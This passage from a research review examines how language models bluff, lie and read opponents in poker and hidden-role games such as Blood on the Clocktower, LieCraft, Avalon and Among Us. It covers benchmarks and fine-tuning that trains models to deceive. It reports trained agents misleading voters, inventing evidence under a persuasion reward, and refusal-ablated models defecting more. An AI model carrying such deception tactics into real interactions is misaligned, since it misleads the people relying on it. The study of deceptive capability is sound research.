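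Against the four conventional programs, ToolPoker won an average of 6.8 chips per match in Leduc and 45 in limit hold'em. The model trained without the tool had lost about 45 chips per match in Leduc and 78 in limit hold'em. ToolPoker lost only 3 chips to CFR+ in Leduc and 5 to DeepCFR in limit hold'em. Its remaining mistakes came from describing the position wrongly to the solver or not following the solver's answer.

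These results show that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn to operate a solver, but not that it learned to bluff, because the solver decides when to bet a weak hand and training rewards the model for agreeing with it. A person who knew nothing about poker would also bluff well if they typed each position into the solver accurately. Greenblatt and colleagues' standard for drawing out a skill rules out this kind of help.

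The distinction matters a great deal where no solver exists, as in a negotiation, which lacks the exact rules and complete list of possible moves that a solver needs. In poker, it may not matter much to someone worried about what an AI system could do, since a system that bluffs through a solver still wins the chips.

A direct test of whether the model has absorbed the solver's strategy would be to remove the solver after training and measure how the model plays. Another would be to have the solver return bad advice, such as betting every jack, and see whether the model follows it. Dai and colleagues discuss intermittent access to the solver. They report that the model's factual accuracy dropped first, while its explanations stayed principled and consistent with its actions, and they take this as a sign that it had absorbed the strategy. But those scores are for explanations, and the 5,000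 examples alone had already produced good-sounding explanations in a model that played badly. Dai and colleagues give no results in chips for play without the solver.

Researchers paired language models with separate planners before ToolPoker. Cicero, which Meta's researchers presented in 2022, reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and can break them. According to Li and colleagues, it did so by combining language models with strategic planning. Because conversation is part of Diplomacy, Cicero's language models had more to contribute than a model that passes positions to a solver. But the result came from the combination, so it doesn't show how well a language model alone would have planned.

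### The claim of a fundamental limit

Dai and colleagues conclude that their tool-free training reveals "fundamental limitations" of language models in such games. Elsewhere they write, more cautiously, that models alone cannot "yet" play optimally and reason precisely. The stronger claim is that the limits are fixed, which one failed attempt at training can't establish.

The method brought the model close to even with CFR+ in Kuhn poker, so it can teach some poker. But the experiment doesn't show that the gains had stopped. The researchers trained one model, with 7 billion parameters, on about 5,000 examples, and don't show how its play improved with more data or longer training. Among the untrained Qwen2.5 models, the average loss in Leduc fell from 135.5 chips at 3 billion parameters to 73 at 7 billion and 9 at 72 billion. The 72-billion-parameter model, which the researchers didn't train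 with this method, did better against the four programs than the 7-billion-parameter model did after training.

Five thousand examples is also few for this purpose. Suits don't matter in Leduc, so the game has 288 distinct decisions, 18 in the first betting round and 270 in the second. Even if every example had come from Leduc, there would be only about 17 per decision, a tenth of the roughly 170 needed to tell a betting rate of a third from a quarter. A model can apply what it learns from one decision to another, so it may need fewer than 170 for each, but 17 leaves little margin.

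To explain why they used so few examples, Dai and colleagues cite *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* (Wang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) as finding that Leduc takes at least 400,000, each an action without an explanation. Wang and colleagues did not establish a minimum. They sampled 400,000 examples for each of three poker games and later estimated that training on Leduc roughly levelled off at 250,000. Either figure is at least 50 times the number Dai and colleagues used in their tool-free attempt. Wang and colleagues also drew the opposite conclusion, that language models can master complex card games with enough good data.

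Their poker results don't fully support that conclusion either. The teacher in all three poker games was a DQN, the same kind of network that several untrained models beat in Dai and colleagues' Leduc matches, and the opponent acted at random. Nobody can predict a random opponent, and bluffing against one has little of its usual purpose. Wang and colleagues also kept only the winner's decisions from each game, which discards every bluff that an opponent called and beat. Three models from different developers started with Leduc scores between 0.52 and 0.63, and all finished at 1.24. This suggests that they had copied everything their teacher could offer, in which case the levelling off was due to the teacher, not the models.

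| Study | Size of models trained on poker (parameters) | Training examples | Had the gains levelled off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues | 2, 7 and 8 billion | 110,000 | Still rising at the last of three reported checkpoints |
| Maugin and Cazenave | 1 and 8 billion | 320,000 human decisions, then 270,000 solver positions for the 8-billion model | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | 7, 8 and 9 billion | 400,000 per game | In Leduc, at roughly 250,000 |
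| Dai and colleagues, without the tool | 7 billion | About 5,000, then practice with rewards | Not reported |

All of these models are small by 2026 standards, and the two best studies of imitation found large gains. Zhuang and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the positions they had collected, and agreement with the solver rose from 70% to 81% between the last two checkpoints. These gains are good evidence that a lack of practice explains much of the weakness in choosing single actions. They are weaker evidence about bluffing at the right rate, because none of the four studies measured a trained model's exploitability.

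The comparison between ToolPoker and the tool-free model can't separate the effect of the solver from the effect of training, because the two models were trained differently. ToolPoker's reinforcement fine-tuning used 400,000 positions labeled with the solver's actions, while the tool-free model practiced against a random player. Dai and colleagues had ruled out building a data set that large with a written explanation for every action because it would be too expensive, but ToolPoker's data set left out the explanations. The comparison lacks a model that trains on the same 400,000 positions and then plays without a solver.

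Leduc is small enough for researchers to run that control properly. They could train models of several sizes on 5,000, 50,000 and 400,000 examples of the solver's probabilities, then calculate each model's exploitability exactly. If exploitability fell steadily as the data grew, that would suggest the models had lacked training data. The case for a fixed limit would be much stronger than it is now if exploitability levelled off well above zero at every model size and changes to the training method couldn't lower it.

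## Hidden-role games played by frontier models

In a social deduction game, players hold hidden roles and try to find or protect a secret team. A bluff in these games, unlike one in poker, is usually a false story that the liar has to keep consistent while other players question it. Players need social reading (inferring hidden roles and future decisions from what others say and do) and social influence (changing others' votes by what they say). Researchers have fine-tuned some models for Werewolf and a similar game, Avalon, but this section covers general models that testers only prompted.

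### Blood on the Clocktower

In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Patel (2026) spent about $20,000 having models play Blood on the Clocktower, a game similar to Werewolf but more complex. Each player belongs to a good or an evil team and has a role with its own power. The evil players know one another, and one of them is the Demon. The good players know only their own roles. Every day, the players talk and vote on whom to execute, and every night the Demon kills someone. The good team wins by executing the Demon before the evil team kills off the good players.

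Good roles often supply clues, but the rules can make a clue false, so two players can contradict each other without either of them lying. Clocktower Radio's *How It Works*, which describes a separate project with the same game, gives the example of the Fortune Teller, who picks two players each night and learns whether either is the Demon. One innocent player always shows up as a Demon too.

Patel ranked the models on 386 games. In each, copies of one model played the whole good team and copies of another played the whole evil team. The benchmark then replayed the deal with the sides swapped, as its description, quoted by the blogger Zvi, in *AI #194*, explains. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, came first, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Elo ratings come from chess, and they turn a gap of D points into an expected win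 rate:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For a gap of 430 points, 10^(−1.075) is about 0.084, and 1/1.084 is 92%, which matches Patel's figure. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language article about the benchmark, adds that Astra was 580 points above GPT-5.4, OpenAI's March model. The last row of the table follows from the other two.

| Stronger model | Weaker model | Elo gap | Expected win rate |
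|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.4 | 580 | 97% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 4.6 | 430 | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | 150 | 70% |

The 386 games are a small sample for ranking many models. By 13 May 2026, Clocktower Radio had recorded 1,560 games, and its ratings still had margins of error of about 50 to 130 points. Astra's lead over Opus 4.6 would remain clear even with margins twice as wide, but smaller gaps in Patel's ranking may not.

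### A sacrificed teammate

In one of Patel's games, Astra played evil and Claude Opus 5.5 played good. The Demon, a player named Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that gets a clue about who is evil. Harper's teammate Alex was the Baron, whose power doesn't require the Baron to stay alive. Alex suggested that Harper accuse him, and explained why in a private message: "I'm expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper." (The Undertaker is a good role that learns the identity of an executed player.)

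Harper made the accusation and the good players executed Alex. The real Undertaker then announced that Alex had been the Baron and concluded that Harper's clue was real. Harper became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

The Undertaker's news was true, but the good players gave it too much weight. Suppose that at first they thought Harper equally likely to be honest or evil. Suppose also that an honest Investigator accuses the right player half the time, and that an evil player posing as the Investigator accuses a teammate with probability s. After the announcement, the chance that Harper is honest is

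0.5 / (0.5 + s).

If evil players sacrifice a teammate one time in twenty, the chance is 91%. If they do it half the time, the chance is 50%, and players learn nothing about Harper from the announcement. Like betting with a jack in Kuhn poker, sacrificing a teammate works only against opponents who expect it to be rare, so a player needs to predict what opponents expect to know when to do it.

Alex's message is good evidence of planning, because it named the role that later cleared Harper. We can infer little from it about how often Astra plans this well, since Patel picked the game for being striking. Astra may also have read about the trick, which is common in such games. The Decoder reported that in an earlier benchmark by the company Foaster, a model playing a werewolf sacrificed its teammate to gain trust.

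Blanco writes that the benchmark's site has published 538 games with every player's private reasoning. Anyone could use these to count how often evil teams sacrifice a teammate and check whether they do it more against good teams that trust easily. If they do, the models are predicting their opponents, while a constant rate would look more like a memorised trick.

### Better at lying, or harder to fool?

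According to Patel, whom Zvi quotes, OpenAI's models now treat any single piece of evidence as doubtful and compare it with the events of several days, while Anthropic's tend to accept reported information as true. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted the Undertaker's announcement in this way. Blanco reports that OpenAI's lead is in the good role and that the two companies' models are nearly equal at lying. Patel's remark supports the first claim, but the second is less certain because Blanco's article is a secondary report and the ratings can be interpreted in more than one way.

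Since the benchmark swaps the sides, Astra should play Opus 4.6 equally often in each role. To win 92% overall, it must win at least 84% in each role, including as the evil team, because it can't win more than 100% in the other. Astra could be winning as the evil team because it lies well or because Opus 4.6 is too easily deceived. We can't determine which from any number of games between the two, because a skilled liar can win as often against a
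 good lie detector as a clumsy liar does against a poor one.

If Astra and Opus 5.5 each play evil against a good team played by the same third model, any difference in their results comes from their play as evil. A tournament in which every model plays every other provides such comparisons. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* used them to give seven models separate ratings as werewolf and as villager.

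Clocktower Radio also publishes results by role. They cover an older generation of models, in May 2026.

| Model | Games won as good | Games won as evil |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 83% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 81% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning | 79% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 76% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 72% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 71% | 46% |
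| Kimi K2.6 | 69% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% | 37% |
| *All 27 entries* | 60% | 40% |

The four OpenAI entries in the table averaged 76% as good and 52% as evil, compared with about 69% and 43% for the two Claude models, so OpenAI's lead was about the same in both roles. Each lead is only slightly larger than its standard error, so the table neither supports nor refutes Blanco's claim, which also concerns newer models.

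Lying and reading opponents seem to be somewhat separate skills. DeepSeek V3.2 did far worse than Claude Opus 4.6 in the good role but almost as well in the evil role. Across all 27 entries, win rates ranged from 13% to 83% in the good role and from 17% to 63% in the evil role, so models may differ more in how well they read opponents than in how well they lie. Individual win rates are unreliable, though. In Clocktower Radio's table of 1 May, Kimi K2.6 had won 74% of its evil games after 34 matches, but less than two weeks later its rate had fallen to 62%.

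### Recognising copies of oneself

Zvi points out that a model in Patel's benchmark coordinates with copies of itself and might also detect them. One model plays every good role and another plays every evil role, so the two teams write in different styles. A good player who notices this can identify the evil team by its style, without any deduction.

Even a faint hint about which model is speaking would help a good player. An eight-player game has two evil players, so a good player with no other information gives each of the other seven a 2/7 chance, or 29%, of being evil. If someone's phrasing is three times as likely to come from the other model as from the player's own, that chance rises to 55%. The evil players gain nothing comparable, since they know their teammates from the start. A model that was unusually good at recognising its own style would therefore seem better at detecting lies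 than it is, and this could explain some of OpenAI's reported lead in the good role. Having the models swap sides doesn't remove the effect, because the better recogniser keeps its advantage whenever it plays good.

Copies probably also plan together more easily. When Alex offered to die, another copy of Astra had to see the point of the offer. But copies may share blind spots. Suppose that each of five good players has a 40% chance of believing a certain lie. A majority believes it 32% of the time if they judge independently, and 40% of the time if they always judge alike. It is therefore hard to say which team benefits more overall.

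One simple check is to let the players exchange a few messages on a neutral subject before anyone receives a clue, and then ask each good player to name an evil one. They should be right 29% of the time by guessing, and a much higher score would mean that style reveals the teams. A more thorough check uses mixed teams, with models assigned to seats at random, so that style carries no information about who is evil. Testers could then have another model reword every message in the same plain style while keeping its claims, in both the mixed and the one-model games because rewording might make everyone less persuasive. If the good team's win rate falls in the one-model games but not in the mixed ones, recognizing style was helping the good team.

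### What the harness contributes

Another of Patel's games shows how a change of prompt might help the good team. Claude Opus 5.5 played evil against Claude Opus 4.6. The good players had correctly identified Jules as the Demon, but one evil player had a role that would make her the new Demon if he died. She joined the call to execute him, on the condition that if the game continued after his death, the town would next execute Harper, who claimed to be the Saint. Harper really was the Saint, a good player whose execution makes the good team lose at once, but agreed to the deal.

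The game normally ends when the Demon dies, but it continues if someone replaces him. When the game continued after Jules died, either he was not the Demon or he was and someone had replaced him. The trap relied on overlooking the second possibility, in which the continuing game is no evidence against Harper, and inferring that Jules was innocent and Harper had misled everyone.

Clocktower Radio requires its models to write out several possible worlds before they act. It reports that play "improved significantly across the board" with this requirement, even for models that already reason at length. Like advice to count an opponent's folds, the requirement supplies a method but no conclusions, so a large gain would suggest that the models already had skill they weren't using, at least in reading other players.

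The claim comes without figures, however, and games between models are a poor way to measure an improvement they all share, because win rates may not change if both teams get better. A cleaner test would put the same model on both teams, impose the requirement on only one, and then switch which team has it. This would also show whether thinking through possible worlds helps liars, who need to know which stories the evidence still allows.

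Memory is another part of the harness that affects the results. Clocktower Radio has models compress the game's history into short notes, to imitate the imperfect memory of human players. A model that has lost its notes can't keep a lie consistent, however well it understands lying. Clocktower Radio's *Changelog* (2026) records that in March it raised the number of recent events a player could keep from 20 to 30, and stopped models from accidentally wiping their memory.

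Differences of this kind may explain why the two Clocktower projects disagree. In Blanco's figures, Claude Opus 4.6 is about 150 points above GPT-5.4. In Clocktower Radio's table of 13 May, GPT-5.4 was 64 points above Opus 4.6, even though it played with a low reasoning setting. Chance could explain part of the disagreement, since the two ratings had margins of 53 and 70 points. But the results differ by 214 points, which is half of Astra's lead over Opus 4.6. The conclusion that Astra is better is therefore safer than any exact figure for its lead.

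### What fast progress shows

Patel sees the rise from Opus 4.6 to Astra, released only seven months apart, as a sign that models have become much better at staying coherent over a long game, coordinating and reasoning strategically. A weakness that fades that quickly between generations can't have been a permanent limit on language models. The remaining weaknesses could still be permanent, and Patel also saw limits in how the models plan and reason over long stretches.

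The ranking doesn't show why the models improved. OpenAI may have trained Astra on hidden-role games, which would point to a training-data gap in the earlier models. It may instead have trained Astra on other long tasks whose benefits carried over. Astra could also score higher by making better use of a long record, without understanding lies any better. As with poker, outsiders can't check which of these explanations is right.

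General ability probably matters a lot in these games. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings in every game when Google's Game Arena added Werewolf and poker in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. Kelly names the same two models as the leaders in chess, which has no hidden roles. They may lead in all three games because they make fewer mistakes of any kind.

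As in the poker contests between models, a high win rate may be due in large part to weak opponents. Ranked games against experienced people would help show how well Astra plays. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi notes in *AI #195*.

Another drawback of Blood on the Clocktower is that people have written about it at length, so its standard tricks may be in a model's training data. A newly invented game would avoid this problem. If the newest models also led in that game, training on familiar hidden-role games would be a less likely explanation for their progress.

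### Unwilling or unable

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) invented such a game in *LieCraft*, partly for this reason and also to measure reluctance. Most hidden-role games assign the liars, but in LieCraft each of the five players secretly chooses at the start of a mission whether to cooperate or defect. Defectors then learn everyone's role and sabotage the mission while pretending to help.

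The players take turns adding a card to the mission from a shared hand. At the end of each round, everyone sees the five cards but not who played which. One defector can sabotage a mission by playing three harmful cards over its course. Five perfect cooperators would play that many about 9% of the time through bad luck, so a defector can blame chance. The players talk after each round, and at the end the cooperators may accuse someone. A successful defector earns a large bonus unless the cooperators catch a defector.

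Olson and colleagues ran more than 1,000 games with 12 models and scored three things separately:

- *Willingness* is how often a model chooses to defect.
- *Skill at deceiving* is how often it outscores the cooperators when it defects.
- *Accuracy of accusation* is how well it identifies defectors, with more credit when there are fewer to find.

For example, if one of the other four players is a defector, a correct accusation earns 4 points, a false one loses 1.25 and accusing nobody earns 0.5. A cooperator should therefore accuse a player only if it thinks the probability that the player is the defector is more than one third. Each table had five different models, so teammates were never copies of the same model.

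The game also came in ten settings with the same rules, from a fantasy quest to a hospital where defectors secretly favour some patients. The table shows how often six of the models chose to defect. The last column gives each model's rating for overall play in both roles, on a scale where a new player starts at 25.

| Model | All ten settings | Fantasy | Hospital | Criminal | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
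| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 24% | 0% | 26% | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 29% | 3% | 43% | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 22% | 88% | 21% | 29% | 27.2 |
| o4-mini | 22% | 57% | 16% | 31% | 24.5 |
| Gemma3-27B | 47% | 15% | 64% | 88% | 21.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 87% | 71% | 84% | 21.8 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet defected least often but was the most successful defector, winning nearly half the time when it chose that role. A test that only counted deceptions would have ranked it as the least capable of the 12 models, although it was mostly unwilling to defect. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected in four missions out of five but deceived less effectively than Claude, so its weakness was skill. It was also the most accurate accuser, which is another sign that a model can read opponents well without lying as well. Some small models were unable to play. Olson and colleagues found that models with 20 billion parameters or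 fewer struggled and might tell the other players that they were defectors.

Claude's success rate is based on few cases. At the minimum of 30 games per setting, it would have defected in about 49 of 900 missions, giving the success rate a standard error of about seven percentage points. About 45 of those defections would have come from two settings, the fantasy quest and the criminal gang. Claude also chose when to defect and may have picked the easiest moments. The result shows that it could deceive well in some settings, but provides almost no evidence of how well it would deceive in the hospital setting.

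The differences between settings are the best evidence of reluctance to defect. The rules were the same, so a model playing only for points would have had no reason to defect in 24% of fantasy missions and none of the hospital ones. The criminal setting fits the same pattern, because the morality is reversed and the defector apparently helps undercover police. Qwen2.5 was even more sensitive to the setting, defecting in 88% of fantasy missions and 21% of hospital ones. But Gemma3-27B defected more in the hospital than in the fantasy quest, so not every model shows the same moral reluctance.

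The overall rate of defection is harder to interpret. Even the best defector lost more often than it won, so a model might cooperate out of prudence. Olson and colleagues tested this by multiplying the rewards by ten. Most of the open models they tried hardly changed their choices when every reward grew, but some reacted when only the reward for catching a defector grew. Risk therefore seems to influence some models' choices, alongside any moral reluctance.

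They also tested altered versions of the open models. Developers make these by finding the direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusing requests and removing it from the model's parameters. If reluctance had been hiding a strong skill, the altered models should have deceived more often and more successfully. The Gemma and DeepSeek versions did defect much more often, and the Qwen and Llama versions somewhat more, but the altered models were worse at achieving their aims. For these models, unwillingness to deceive was probably not the main obstacle. However, the editing may have damaged other abilities, so testers should also compare how well both versions play as cooperators. Removing a model's tendency to refuse requests may also leave its tendency to avoid lying in place.

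Defectors may also show a subtler reluctance in what they say. Olson and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' successful deceptive speech into four types. Ten of the 12 models had none that it classed as outright falsehood. They mostly steered the discussion or shifted blame to someone else. This seems to conflict with the paper's claim that all the models "outright lie", although the count leaves out lies that failed. The models may have been avoiding false statements, or steering may have worked better because a false claim is easier to check.

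LieCraft tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the newer models in Patel's games showed little reluctance to lie when assigned an evil role. Astra, playing the Demon, publicly claimed a false role, and Claude Opus 5.5 set a trap for the Saint. Even in Clocktower Radio's older results, the Claude models don't stand out as poor liars. Opus 4.6's win rate was 26 percentage points lower as evil than as good, compared with gaps of 29 points for GPT-5.5 and 36 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A model that lies freely in an assigned role might still refuse to choose that role, or to play it in a hospital setting.

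Testers could separate these possibilities by running each LieCraft setting twice with current models, once letting them choose their roles and once assigning roles at random. The models' choices in the first run would show how willing they are to defect. Random assignment would measure skill without letting a model choose when to defect, and would produce enough defections to compare the settings. If a model assigned to defect played well in the fantasy quest but badly in the hospital under identical rules, it would have the skill and be holding it back in the hospital.

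## Reinforcement fine-tuning in social deduction games

Outsiders can't check whether practice made Astra better at hidden-role games. Researchers who train a model themselves can compare its play before and after, and change the reward to see which kind of practice helps. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues did both with small open models in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (October 2026). Their paper is the most direct test so far of whether training gives language models the skills that help in these games.

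### The games and the training loop

Zhang and colleagues report results for five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-7B, GLM-4-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. They also list Llama-3.1-8B but give no results for it. The models played six games. Players vote to remove a suspect in Werewolf and in One Night Werewolf, which has a single discussion and vote. In Avalon and Secret Hitler, they judge one another by their votes on teams or governments. In Spyfall and Deception: Murder in Hong Kong, they use questions or clues to find a player who is hiding something.

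Many of the detailed results come from the game Avalon. A few evil players, who know one another, hide in a mostly good group. A leader proposes a team for a mission, everyone votes on the team, and evil members of an approved team can make the mission fail. One good player, Merlin, knows who is evil but has to hide this knowledge. If the good side wins the missions, an evil player called the Assassin gets one guess at who Merlin is, and a correct guess wins the game for evil.

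In each round of training, the model plays several complete games, usually as one player, with fixed models as the other players. A program that knows the hidden roles scores each game, and the training algorithm compares the scores across these games, as in the mathematics experiments.

### Winning as the only reward

Zhang and colleagues first used an outcome-only reward of 1 if the model's side won and 0 if it lost, so the average reward is the win rate.

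| Game | Average over the run | End of the run | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Hitler | 0.61 | 0.63 | |
| One Night Werewolf | 0.52 | Close to the start | |
| Deception | 0.48 | 0.50 | Peak of 0.75 |
| Spyfall | 0.40 | 0.50 | |
| Avalon | 0.25 | 0.39 | Start of 0.23 |
| Werewolf | Not given | 0.38 | Peak of 0.88 |

Secret Hitler, which they consider the clearest success, may simply have been an easier game to win. The model's final win rate in it is barely above its average for the whole run. In Avalon, the win rate rose by 16 points, but the low average means that the model spent most of the run near its starting level.

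The peaks may be due to luck. The paper doesn't say how many games each point averages, but most of the peaks and end points are close to multiples of one eighth, as they would be if each point averaged eight games. In that case, a player with an even chance in every game would score 0.88 or more in 3.5% of steps.

The outcome of a game is very weak evidence about the quality of any one remark in it. If a well-judged accusation raised a villager's chance of winning from 50% to 52%, it would take about 5,000 games with the accusation and 5,000 without it to detect the difference with reasonable confidence. The reward also credits every foolish remark in a game that the villager's teammates won, and penalises every good one in a game they lost.

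The Assassin was the only one of four roles that improved clearly and steadily when Zhang and colleagues kept the model in a single Avalon role throughout training, with the same outcome-only reward. In a five-player game, three players are good, so an Assassin who guesses at random finds Merlin a third of the time. When the game comes down to that guess, an Assassin who always guesses right wins three times as often. A few dozen games are enough to detect that difference.

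The trained Assassin also talked less, often giving short replies that agreed with the others, and focused on the final guess. The reward had taught it to read other players, but there was no sign that it had learned to deceive them. The Minion, an evil role that depends more on concealment and persuasion, did not improve reliably.

### A reward for reading other players

To reward social reading directly, Zhang and colleagues gave a model part of a game's record and asked it to identify each player's side in Avalon or name the werewolves in Werewolf. A program compared the answer with the true roles. For a list of suspects, the paper's usual score is

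F1 = 2 × correct names / (names given + actual werewolves).

A model that names three players, including both werewolves, scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8. It scores poorly if it names everyone or makes only one safe guess.

| Model | Avalon, early in training | Avalon, late | Werewolf, early | Werewolf, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
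| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Placeholder | Placeholder | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Every completed run improved. The Avalon scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that calls every player good in a five-player game is right 60% of the time. Two of the models started below 60%, and three finished only about ten points above it. Qwen2.5-7B's final score of 0.78 is much harder to explain without real inference.

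Zhang and colleagues call DeepSeek-7B's Avalon curve a placeholder. In early runs, the model improved at recognising one side at the expense of the other, so they changed its reward to plain accuracy. They had not finished the new run. Plain accuracy is a questionable choice, since a model can raise it by calling more players good. Changing the reward for one model after seeing a disappointing curve would also make a later success less convincing.

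A separate analysis of Qwen2.5-7B provides better evidence, because it follows the model's beliefs as a game goes on.

| Point in the game | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Avalon, mission 1 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Avalon, mission 2 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Avalon, mission 3 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Werewolf, day 1 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Werewolf, day 2 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Werewolf, day 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

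Before training, the model's judgements got worse as evidence accumulated during a game. By the end of training, they were much better late in the game than at the beginning. This result counts against the idea that models are inherently unable to keep revising their beliefs about many hidden possibilities, at least in games of this length. The question is easier on day 3 because fewer suspects remain alive, but that should have helped the untrained model too. The analysis covers one representative run, so the exact figures may not hold for others.

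The general improvement held when Zhang and colleagues repeated the Werewolf training with four random seeds. The reward rose by 14.8, 17.4, 20.2 and 35.7 percentage points. The model's answers didn't consistently get longer, so length doesn't explain the gains.

According to the abstract, training also improved predictions of other players' future decisions, but the paper gives no separate results for this. The evidence on opponent prediction therefore covers only working out who a player is, and it is unclear whether the models learned to anticipate what that player will do.

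### A reward for changing votes

Social influence is closer to bluffing. In One Night Werewolf, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to play the Minion, who knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf survives. The Minion picked an innocent player as its target and earned more reward when other players voted for that target and not for the Werewolf. Since the Minion knows the truth, it can hardly earn this reward without misleading someone.

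In Avalon, the model wrote one message about a proposed team. The other players voted once without seeing the message and again after reading it. The reward depended on whether the final vote matched the model's goal and on how many votes moved toward it. If one of four other players supported the team before the message and three did afterwards, support rose by 50 percentage points.

The table shows the gains from the first 20 training steps to the last 20, in percentage points.

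| Model | Votes for the Minion's target | Votes kept off the Werewolf | Werewolf team's wins | Avalon team votes that went the intended way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 28.7 | 36.5 | 48.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 12.2 | 16.5 | 21.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.8 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 10.6 |

The Minion chose its own target, so it could have raised its score without persuading anyone by picking a player the others already suspected. But that alone would not have moved votes away from the Werewolf, and many votes did move in DeepSeek-7B's games. DeepSeek-7B's gain is the strongest evidence in the paper that training can improve deception. It doesn't show whether the model learned to mislead or only stopped holding back an ability it already had, since the reward would encourage either.

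Gains varied widely across four runs with Qwen2.5-7B (7.0, 10.9, 16.5 and 26.3 points), so the gains of 2 to 6 points in the other three models may be due to chance. Size doesn't explain the differences between models, because the 14-billion-parameter model improved less than both 7-billion-parameter ones.

The Avalon test measures influence more directly because it compares votes with and without the message. Adding a neutral message as a control would show how much votes change just because players vote a second time. But the test doesn't measure deception specifically, because an honest player also wants the group to approve a good team.

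In both tests, Zhang and colleagues counted votes and did not analyse how the messages worked. They acknowledge that a message might succeed through evidence, clarity, repetition, confidence or a weakness specific to the models reading it. Qwen2.5-7B wrote much longer messages as the Minion as training went on, so it may have learned partly to overwhelm its listeners.

### Listening and speaking in Among Us

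Zhang and colleagues changed the task along with the reward, so we can't tell from their results how much the reward alone contributed. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison in a simplified version of Among Us. Crewmates move between rooms doing tasks while a hidden imposter kills them. When someone reports a body, the survivors talk and vote on whom to eject.

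The main experiments used RWKV, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. Sarkar and colleagues trained some crewmates mainly on whether they won, with small rewards for finished tasks. For others, they added one or two further signals:

- *Listening.* Between messages, the program asks each crewmate who the imposter is and trains it to give the true answer a higher probability.
- *Speaking.* After each message, the program adds up the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to the true imposter. The speaker's reward is the change in this sum.

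If three crewmates assign the imposter probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 before a message and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 after it, the sum rises from 1.0 to 1.6. The model that sent the message immediately earns a reward of 0.6, even if its team later loses.

Untrained crewmates won less than 20% of their games. Training on wins helped considerably, and crewmates also trained with signals for listening and speaking won about twice as often as those trained without them. Most of that gain came from the listening signal. The speaking signal added relatively little, partly because models that had learned to listen already shared useful suspicions.

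Rewarding only the outcome could even destroy a skill. Sarkar and colleagues trained one model first on listening and then only on winning. It soon lost its ability to identify the imposter and voted for every player with equal probability. Anyone who saw only the final model might have concluded that it couldn't learn to read other players, though it had done so earlier in the experiment.

The same paper also tested listening practice on models of different sizes. Before practice, models with 169 million to 7 billion parameters identified the imposter 14% to 22% of the time. Afterwards, the smallest scored 60% and the largest, with about 40 times as many parameters, scored 65%. Practice added more than 40 percentage points at every size, far more than the five-point difference between the smallest and largest models after practice. This is strong evidence that the models were poor at social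 reading because of a gap in their training data, though these models are old and small.

As a side effect of the speaking reward, crewmates sometimes made up evidence to persuade the others to eject the real imposter. The reward is given for moving listeners' beliefs towards the truth, even if the argument is false. Sarkar and colleagues are unsure whether larger models would do the same, since a small model may partly be misremembering what it saw.

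They also trained imposters, reversing the speaking reward so that an imposter gained when crewmates became less sure of its identity. These imposters copied the way crewmates talked and tried to shift blame by accusing someone else. But untrained imposters also did this to some extent, and crewmates trained against the improving imposters still won 51% to 56% of games. Those win rates can't show how much the imposters learned, because the crewmates were improving at the same time.

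### Training a whole team

Zhang and colleagues next combined reading and influence, first testing them with added instructions and no training. The reading instructions required a model to keep explicit beliefs about everyone's role, and the influence instructions required it to state its intended effect on the other players. The table shows how often the good side won at Werewolf.

| Model | Neither | Reading only | Influence only | Both | Gain from both (points) |
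|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% | 13 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% | 5 |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% | 3 |

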